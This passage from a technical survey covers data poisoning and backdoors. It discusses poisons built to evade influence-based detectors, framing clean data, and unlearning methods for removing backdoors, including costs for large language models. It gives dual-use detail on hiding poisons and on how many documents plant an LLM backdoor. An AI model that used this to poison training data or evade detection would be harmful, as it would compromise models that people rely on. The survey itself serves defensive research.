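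Hiding poisons by making their gradients less aligned with the target's should also weaken them. For a small training step, the change in the target's loss is roughly the learning rate times the lengths of the poison's and target's gradients times the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose 50 poisons, each with a cosine of 0.8 and a gradient of length 1, are just enough to change the model's answer. If the attacker reduces the cosine to 0.2, the same effect takes 200 poisons, or 50 with gradients four times as long. More poisons are harder to insert, and longer gradients usually mean a higher loss, which other detectors can pick up. This calculation ignores how the gradients change during training, so the trade-off may be less strict in practice.

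Hammoudeh and Lowd tested two attackers of this kind in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*. The first used a fixed backdoor trigger but chose which photographs to put it on, picking the 150 out of 2,000 candidates that looked least influential on a copy of the defender's model. The copy even had the same random starting parameters, which a real attacker would not normally know.

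The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve for finding the poisons. The attacker's copy was trained on either clean or backdoored data. TracInCP is the version of TracIn that scores every training example at each saved checkpoint.

| Choice of photographs | GAS | TracInCP |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.997 | 0.613 |
| Least influential, clean copy | 0.925 | 0.356 |
| Least influential, backdoored copy | 0.940 | 0.772 |

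GAS still found most of the poisons. TracInCP did much worse in one case and better in the other, so choosing photographs with low GAS scores doesn't reliably hide them from TracInCP.

The second attacker could change the poisons more freely. Hammoudeh and Lowd used the clean-label attack on which their method had done worst, the one that surrounds a target photograph with altered images of another class. They designed these images to make the model misclassify the target while keeping their estimated GAS scores low. The area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.73 to 0.68 for finding the poisons and from 0.86 to 0.78 for finding the target among many test images. The target therefore still usually ranked first or close to it.

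These effects are small compared with the variation between trials. On average, the poisons became harder to find for three of the four pairs of classes and slightly easier for the fourth. The step that removes suspicious training data removed about 40% of the poisons on average, compared with 65% in the original experiment. It still stopped the attack on the chosen target and removed only 0.05% of the clean data.

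The experiment gives only weak evidence of a trade-off between strong and inconspicuous poisons. The attack succeeded 77.9% of the time in the original experiment and about 63% of the time in this one. However, computing the extra objective took so much memory that the researchers had to use fewer poisons and fewer checkpoints, and they report that this alone reduced the success rate to 64.3%. Hiding the poisons therefore seems to have lowered the success rate by only about one percentage point, but it also brought the attacker little benefit. A clearer test would keep the setup fixed and gradually put more weight on hiding the poisons, recording both detection and attack success at each step.

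*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, February 2026) reported that some poisoned fine-tuning data for language models survived 11 data-level defenses. None of these defenses used attribution, so it is unknown whether influence scores would have found the data.

### Making innocent data look guilty

To frame innocent data, an attacker has to make clean training examples get high positive scores on a wrong prediction. Apparently no one has published a demonstration of an attacker shifting the blame for a poison's effect onto chosen clean examples, so the risk is inferred from related results.

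The most direct evidence comes from Yadav and colleagues' study, in which a dishonest trainer could move most of the chosen images to the top of the influence ranking. The same formula can measure influence on a single mistake, so a trainer could plausibly make somebody else's data look responsible for it. But the experiment measured total influence on a whole test set, where a high score meant that an image was valuable, and did not use the scores to assign blame.

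An attacker who controls only some of the training data will find it harder to frame clean examples. The scores of clean examples depend on the other data, because all the examples help determine the parameters and the curvature. But Wang and colleagues' theorem suggests that changing a few examples in a large dataset barely affects the scores of the rest, at least when the loss is strongly convex. Honest participants got lower scores in the distributed training study, but this gave them less credit rather than making them look responsible for harm.

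An attacker could also choose the prediction that the defender investigates. UTrace and Poison Forensics warn of this risk. Hammoudeh and Lowd tested a similar scenario in which a defender ends up deleting clean data.

In one test, a backdoor made a model classify cars with a trigger as dogs. The attacker then put the trigger on photographs of real dogs. The model correctly answered "dog", but the poisons supported that answer so strongly that FIT, the procedure that looks for an attack's target, could mistake such a photograph for a target. Thousands of clean dog photographs also supported the answer, so FIT had to remove a lot of data before the answer changed.

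When the defender treated such a photograph as the target, the procedure removed 28% to 51% of the clean training data, and accuracy on clean test images fell by 6 to 21 percentage points. For cars with the same triggers, it removed almost no clean data. FIT usually rated the cars as more suspicious than the dogs, but its reported false alarm rate on the dogs was between 5% and 20%, depending on the trigger, so an attacker could keep trying different photographs until one caused a false alarm.

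The scores were mostly correct, so this is not quite framing. For two of the three triggers, the poisons still ranked far above most of the clean data, and the procedure removed nearly all of them. The procedure deleted clean data because it kept going after the poisons were gone. For the owners of that data, the practical result would still be much the same as framing.

### Proposed protections

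Yadav and colleagues suggest two defenses against a dishonest trainer but tested neither. The first is a cryptographic proof that training followed the agreed procedure. A zero-knowledge proof could convince an auditor of this without revealing the training data. The second is to check that the model is at a minimum of the training loss, as the influence function assumes.

The second check should work well for logistic regression with a strictly convex loss, because only one set of parameters minimizes the loss. A model with doubled weights would fail the check. The check is much less useful for deep networks, because honest training often stops before reaching a minimum, and a network can have many minima, some of which may give the scores the trainer wants. Neither protection addresses manipulated data, since a trainer can follow the agreed procedure exactly on a poisoned training set.

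For distributed training, Gao and colleagues tested an existing defense that excludes updates far from the majority, but the dishonest participant's updates resembled the others. The defense's precision and recall were at most 2% in the three settings tested, compared with 10% for picking one of the ten participants at random. Gao and colleagues say no defense yet exists specifically for participants' scores in federated learning.

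Hammoudeh and Lowd propose several changes to stop FIT from deleting too much clean data. A person could check the suspected target's true label before any removal begins, which would stop the attack with the dog photographs. The limit on removals could be set to the most data an attacker could plausibly have poisoned. FIT could also remove only examples with unusually high scores, even if the model's answer stays the same. They did not test these changes, but the first two are simple and follow from how the attack works.

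Before anyone accuses a contributor, an independent party can also retrain the model without the suspect data. If the model still makes the same mistake, that data alone did not cause it. If the mistake disappears, the removed data could still be clean, because ordinary mistakes can also depend on clean data. Somebody still has to inspect the removed examples for signs of tampering, and even that may be inconclusive for clean-label poisons.

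## Removing the effect of detected poisons

Deleting poisons from a dataset does not change a model that has already trained on them. The developer can retrain from scratch without the flagged data, keep training the existing model on the remaining data, or use approximate unlearning, which changes the model to resemble one that never trained on the flagged examples. Much of the research on unlearning grew out of privacy laws that let people ask a company to delete their data. In that setting, the company knows exactly which records to remove, so retraining without them is the standard for judging methods that use less compute.

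A developer who finds bad data rarely finds all of it, as Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*. They use the term corrective unlearning for repairing a model when perhaps only part of the bad data is known, for example 50 of the 500 images an attacker altered. The repair should restore correct answers on the inputs that the bad data affected, without lowering accuracy on the rest.

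Goel and colleagues assume that the identified examples are a random sample of all the bad ones. This is realistic if staff carefully inspect a random part of the dataset. A list from an influence method is less representative, because it contains the examples that are easiest for the method to detect.

### Why retraining can bring a backdoor back

The earlier least-squares example, in which 50 training examples share a trigger that goes with values 10 higher, shows how missed poisons can plant a backdoor again. Suppose training also adds a penalty of λw²/2 to the total loss, where w is the trigger's weight. Penalties of this kind are common and keep weights small. If m poisons remain in the data and the other weights stay fixed, the best-fitting weight is

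w = 10m / (m + λ)

The table uses λ = 5.

| Poisons found | Poisons left | Trigger's weight after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 9.1 |
| 50% | 25 | 8.3 |
| 80% | 10 | 6.7 |
| 90% | 5 | 5.0 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

Finding half of the poisons barely weakens the trigger, because no clean example contains the trigger and contradicts the poisons that remain.

Goel and colleagues found the same pattern in neural networks. They poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with the BadNets attack. Retraining without the identified poisons gave no improvement when the developer had identified fewer than 80% of all the poisons. On CIFAR-10, finding 80% still leaves 100 poisoned images, or 0.2% of the training data.

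They also tested label confusion, a kind of systematic label error, by swapping the labels of half of the cats and half of the dogs in CIFAR-10. Here retraining improved the model steadily as the developer identified more errors. Correctly labeled examples of the same animals counteract these errors, but not the backdoor. If the developer removes a share s of the wrong labels, the share of remaining cats and dogs with wrong labels is (1 − s)/(2 − s). This share falls from 50% to 33% when the developer removes half of the errors, and to 17% when the developer removes 80% of them.

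### The recall that retraining needs

In the pretraining experiments described earlier, 250 poisoned documents planted a gibberish backdoor and 100 did not. If an attacker inserts N poisoned documents and a detector with recall R is used to remove them, (1 − R)N remain. Leaving fewer than 250 requires recall above 1 − 250/N, and leaving only 100 requires recall of 1 − 100/N.

| Documents inserted | Recall to get below 250 | Recall to get down to 100 |
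|---|---|---|
| 500 | More than 50% | 80% |
| 1,000 | More than 75% | 90% |
| 10,000 | More than 97.5% | 99% |
| 100,000 | More than 99.75% | 99.9% |

An attacker can therefore make retraining less effective by inserting more documents, though more of them may also be easier to notice. The thresholds are rough, since they come from one kind of backdoor and the number needed could be anywhere between 100 and 250.

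The calculation also treats all poisons as equally harmful. In the eyeglasses attack that Shan and colleagues traced, the poisons their method missed contributed little, so recall understated how well the method worked. Recall can also overstate this if a detector finds mainly the weakest poisons. The share of poisons that must be removed also depends on the type of attack. In the Δ-Influence study, Li and colleagues report that the frequency trigger stopped working only after they removed nearly all of the poisons. They recommend it as a harder test for corrective unlearning than the BadNets patch.

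A second detector helps most when it misses different poisons from the first. Two detectors with 75% recall and independent errors would together miss about 63 of 1,000 poisoned documents. If both missed the same documents, 250 would remain, as many as with one detector.

### Cheaper changes to the existing model

Goel and colleagues compared retraining with four cheaper methods:

- Further training continues the original training procedure on everything except the identified poisons. It took 1,000 steps, compared with 4,000 for the original CIFAR-10 model.
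- Scrub alternates between pushing the model away from its current answers on the identified poisons and preserving its behavior on the remaining data.
- The bad-teacher method trains the model to copy an untrained network on the identified poisons and its own earlier answers on the remaining data.
- Selective synaptic dampening (SSD) shrinks the weights that are unusually important to the identified poisons and does no further training.

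The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on inputs that the bad data did not affect, averaged over different shares of bad data identified. The last column gives the average running time.

| Method | Backdoor, CIFAR-10 | Label confusion, CIFAR-10 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | +0.8 | +0.4 | 50 |
| Further training | +1.0 | +0.8 | 11 |
| Scrub | +0.7 | −3.3 | 17 |
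| Bad teacher | +0.3 | +0.2 | 33 |
| SSD | −8.9 | −1.6 | 2 |

When the developer had identified just 10% of the poisons, only SSD restored correct answers on images with the trigger. But it lowered accuracy on ordinary images and did not help against label confusion. Further training and Scrub share retraining's weakness because they also train on the poisons that the developer missed. Scrub did better than further training on the backdoor but worse on label confusion. The bad-teacher method did poorly on both, probably because it teaches the model to give random answers on poisoned images instead of correct ones.

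Scrub also worked on PCam when few of the poisons had been identified. PCam is a set of lymph-node scans labeled by whether they show cancer. With only two classes, lowering the model's confidence in the wrong class raises its confidence in the right one.

### How selective synaptic dampening works

SSD measures the importance of each weight by how strongly the loss responds to it. For one set of examples, this is roughly the average of the squared gradient entry for that weight. The method then computes

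r = importance for the identified poisons / importance for the remaining data

If r is above a threshold t, SSD shrinks the weight in proportion to 1/r. One simple version multiplies the weight by t/r. With t = 10, a weight with r = 80 shrinks to an eighth of its size, while a weight with r = 2 stays the same.

The missed poisons can't plant the backdoor again because SSD does no further training, but they do affect the ratio, since they are part of the remaining data. Suppose a developer has identified 50 of 500 poisons in CIFAR-10. The other 450 make up 0.9% of the remaining images. A weight that matters only to the trigger then has a ratio of about 1/0.009 = 111. A weight that is equally important to all images has a ratio of 1, so the trigger's weight is still easy to distinguish.

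Goel and colleagues found a few weights with extreme ratios in the backdoored model, some around 800. In the model with confused labels, no ratio reached 200. They conclude that a backdoor depends heavily on a few weights, while confusion between two classes is spread over many. Shrinking enough weights to remove the confusion would also damage the model's ability to recognize other images.

SSD's results depend heavily on its settings, and Goel and colleagues tried 50 combinations for each case. Each combination takes about two minutes, so trying them all could take longer than retraining, although computing the importance values only once could save time. Choosing among the results is also difficult, because the developer may not know the correct answers for affected inputs. Goel and colleagues used the average of accuracy on a validation set and the share of identified poisons for which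 the model's answer changed.

Potion, a later method, improves on SSD and includes a faster search for good settings. The search uses the trade-off between removing the backdoor and protecting the rest of the model. It does not require the number of poisons, and it allows for undiscovered poisons in the remaining data. The tests used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with 0.2%, 1% or 2% of the images poisoned, and the number of poisoned images identified ranged from one to all of them.

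| Method | Poisoning effect removed | Average accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 40.7% | – |
| SSD | 83.4% | 5.7% |
| Potion | 93.7% | 1.4% |

The low figure for retraining is an average that includes many cases where the developer had found only some of the poisons. If the developer finds all of them, retraining should remove almost the entire effect. The tests covered poisoned images, so they don't show whether Potion would also help with label confusion.

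### When the developer has a complete list

Approximate unlearning can fail even when the developer has identified every poison. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di et al., 2024) tested eight algorithms with a complete list of poisons and up to 10% of the original training compute. The tests used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and a 355-million-parameter GPT-2 language model fine-tuned to judge whether film reviews were positive.

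The attacks on the image model included Witches' Brew and an attack that lowers accuracy in general. The attack on GPT-2 poisoned up to 355 reviews containing the trigger word "Disney". Another attack added random noise to some examples, which barely affects accuracy but makes it possible to check whether the model still depends on them. None of the algorithms tested removed the effects of all these attacks. Gradient ascent, which increases the loss on the poisons, partly removed the Witches' Brew attack, but accuracy on ordinary images fell by well over 10%.

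The table shows test accuracy for the attack meant to lower accuracy in general, with 2.5% of the training images poisoned.

| Method | Passes through the data | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (poisoned model) | – | 69.6% |
| Gradient ascent on the poisons | 10 | 10.0% |
| Resetting and retraining the last layers | 10 | 43.3% |
| Further training of the last layers | 10 | 63.8% |
| Scrub | 10 | 84.2% |
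| Further training of the whole network | 10 | 86.7% |
| Training from scratch | 2 | 87.0% |
| Training from scratch | 10 | 89.2% |

Two passes of training from scratch gave a better model than ten passes of any unlearning method. Comparing unlearning only with the poisoned model would not have shown this, because further training raised accuracy by 17 points.

Pawelczyk and colleagues propose, as one explanation, that poisons move a model's parameters further than ordinary examples do, so undoing the change would take more training steps than the compute budget allows. They tested this with simpler models trained on ResNet-18 features, where the best-fitting parameters are easier to find.

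The least-squares example suggests another reason. The gradient for the trigger's weight is −r x, where r is now the residual and x is 1 if the example contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. Since x is 0 on every clean example, further training on clean data without a penalty leaves the weight at 10, however long it lasts. Retraining from scratch can start the weight at zero, and the clean data then leaves it there. In a deep network the trigger shares parameters with ordinary features, so further training can still weaken the trigger's effect, especially with large steps.

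### When the list contains clean examples

Lists of suspected poisons often contain clean examples. Li and colleagues ran the same five methods as Goel and colleagues, but on the images that Δ-Influence flagged, most of which were clean.

Retraining and further training both removed the attacks with little loss of accuracy. On Imagenette, further training gave higher accuracy than retraining. SSD and Scrub also removed the attacks but sharply reduced accuracy. The bad-teacher method did not reliably remove them.

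With retraining, each false positive only removes one clean image from the data. SSD instead shrinks weights that are important to the flagged images. When most of those images are clean, these can include weights that the model needs for ordinary predictions. Scrub pushes the model away from its correct answers on the clean images that were flagged.

Li and colleagues' success with further training seems to conflict with the results of Pawelczyk and colleagues, since both studies used ResNet-18 and tested Witches' Brew. The two studies probably also used similar amounts of further training. Li and colleagues followed the training protocols of Goel and colleagues, whose 1,000 steps of 512 images each amount to about ten passes through CIFAR-10.

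The learning rate may explain part of the difference. Goel and colleagues restarted the original training procedure, whose learning rate was above 0.0025. Pawelczyk and colleagues used at most 0.00005 in the test shown in the table. Larger steps can move the model further from its poisoned state. But the two studies also differed in other ways, including the number of poisons, so a direct comparison would have to vary only the learning rate.

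### Repairing a model from a tenth of the poisons

*Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, by Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), introduces another method, Reload, which combines further training with resetting selected weights. They designed it mainly for privacy requests, so that a company could delete someone's records immediately and repair the model later.

At the end of the original training, the developer saves the gradient of the total loss over all the data. Subtracting the gradient over the remaining data then gives the gradient over the deleted data, even though that data no longer exists:

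gradient on deleted data = saved total gradient − gradient on remaining data

Reload takes one step that raises the loss on the deleted data. For each weight, it then divides the size of the deleted data's gradient by the size of the total gradient. It reinitializes the weights with the smallest ratios and trains the model on the remaining data until it converges.

Resetting the weights with the smallest ratios is almost the opposite of SSD's rule. SSD uses a strong response to the poisons as a sign that a weight is important for them. Newatia and colleagues argue that a small gradient means the weight already fits the deleted data well and should therefore be reset.

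On CIFAR-10 with 100 poisoned images, Reload restored high accuracy on the affected inputs even when the developer had identified only 10 of the poisoned images. This is surprising because the last stage trains on the remaining 90. Perhaps this training is too short for the model to relearn the trigger. If so, the backdoor might return if the developer trains the model further on the same data.

In the CIFAR-100 backdoor test, the bad-teacher method did better than Reload but took much more computation. It did poorly in the other two comparisons. The ranking of methods evidently depends on details of the experiment, so a developer should be cautious about choosing a method based on a single benchmark.

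### How to test the repair

The obvious test is whether the attack still works on new inputs that contain the trigger. The model should also give the right answer on them, since a model that answers at random would stop most attacks too. Goel and colleagues therefore measure accuracy on these inputs against the correct labels. They also check the poisoned training images separately. In some tests with few confused labels, models did well on new images but still gave wrong answers on the mislabeled images they had trained on.

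A high loss on the deleted examples doesn't prove that a repair worked because, as Pawelczyk and colleagues explain, the loss a successful repair should produce depends on what the developer deleted. A model that forgets a random set of clean cat images should still recognize most of them because it was trained on other cats, but it should fail if it forgets every cat image. The best comparison is a model retrained without any of the bad data, which researchers can make when they have planted the poisons themselves.

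Their random-noise test can detect traces that don't affect accuracy. Before training, the researcher adds random noise ξ to some images and keeps a record of it. After the repair, the researcher computes g, the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels of the original image, and calculates

I = (g · ξ) / (ε‖g‖)

where ε is the standard deviation of the noise. If the model no longer depends on the noise, the values of I follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. About 1% of them should then exceed 2.33. If training on the noise has shifted the mean to 1, about 9% exceed it.

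Most of the unlearning algorithms that Pawelczyk and colleagues tested reduced the noise test's detection rate by less than half. Membership inference, which is more common, tests whether an example was in the training data, and accurate versions can require hundreds of additional models. The noise test needs only one training run, but the researcher has to plant the noise in advance, so it can evaluate an unlearning method but can't check a model after a real attack.

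*RESTOR* (Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues, 2025) focuses on whether language models recover knowledge. If poisoned documents taught a model a false fact, a full repair should stop the false answer and restore the true one. A developer should also repeat each test prompt many times, because a weakened backdoor may appear in only a few answers. If nobody knows the trigger, these tests can't rule out that the backdoor remains.

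Tests should also resemble the conditions in which the developer will use the method. They should include several attacks, vary the fraction of poisons that were identified, and use lists of detected poisons that include some clean examples. They should also compare the method with training from scratch with the same amount of computation.

### What removal costs for a large language model

The compute needed to remove the poisons' effect depends mainly on when they entered training. If they were in the fine-tuning data, the developer can return to the model from before fine-tuning and repeat only that stage. This usually takes little compute compared with pretraining, but it fails if too many undetected poisons remain in the new fine-tuning data.

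Poisons in the pretraining corpus take much more compute to remove. Retraining means repeating the entire pretraining run and all the later training. Starting from an early checkpoint saves little compute if the poisons are scattered through the data. With 1,000 poisoned documents in random positions, the model has already trained on about 100 of them after a tenth of the run. A developer who restarted from that point would still have to repeat the other 90%.

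SSD also loses much of its speed advantage when the training set is a pretraining corpus. The CIFAR-10 models were trained for about 41 passes through the images, so computing gradients for every image once took only about 2% as much compute as training. Computing gradients for a whole pretraining corpus can take about as much compute as pretraining, so the developer would have to estimate each weight's importance from a small sample of the corpus.

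The table compares rough costs for a model with 13 billion parameters pretrained on 260 billion tokens, the largest size Souly and colleagues tested.

| Option | Tokens to process | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 260 billion, plus all later training | Missed poisons plant the backdoor again |
| Further training with 10% of the compute | 26 billion | The backdoor survives |
| SSD with a 0.1% sample of the corpus | About 260 million per estimate | The model loses other abilities |

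These estimates cover only computation and don't show that the options that require less of it would work. The tests of SSD and Potion described above used image classifiers. Further training nearly removed the language-switching backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments, but the malicious-command backdoor in Hu and colleagues' agents survived several kinds of later training on clean data.

Reload made a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model forget 1% of the fictional authors it had learned about in fine-tuning. This took less than 8 minutes on one GPU, used less than 0.025% of the remaining data, and changed about 7% of the weights. When Newatia and colleagues tried to remove 5% or 10% of the authors, the model forgot them but became less useful in general. Removing a backdoor planted during pretraining could be harder.

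A developer can also work from the model's behavior instead of a list of bad documents. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* describes training a new model to copy one that has already unlearned a behavior. One commenter discussing that work guessed that a more targeted version might need only 1% of the pretraining compute. For the 13-billion-parameter model, that would equal training on about 2.6 billion tokens. The guess concerned harmful knowledge, which a developer can test for directly. With a backdoor, the developer would first have to know the trigger, or the new model might copy the backdoor too.
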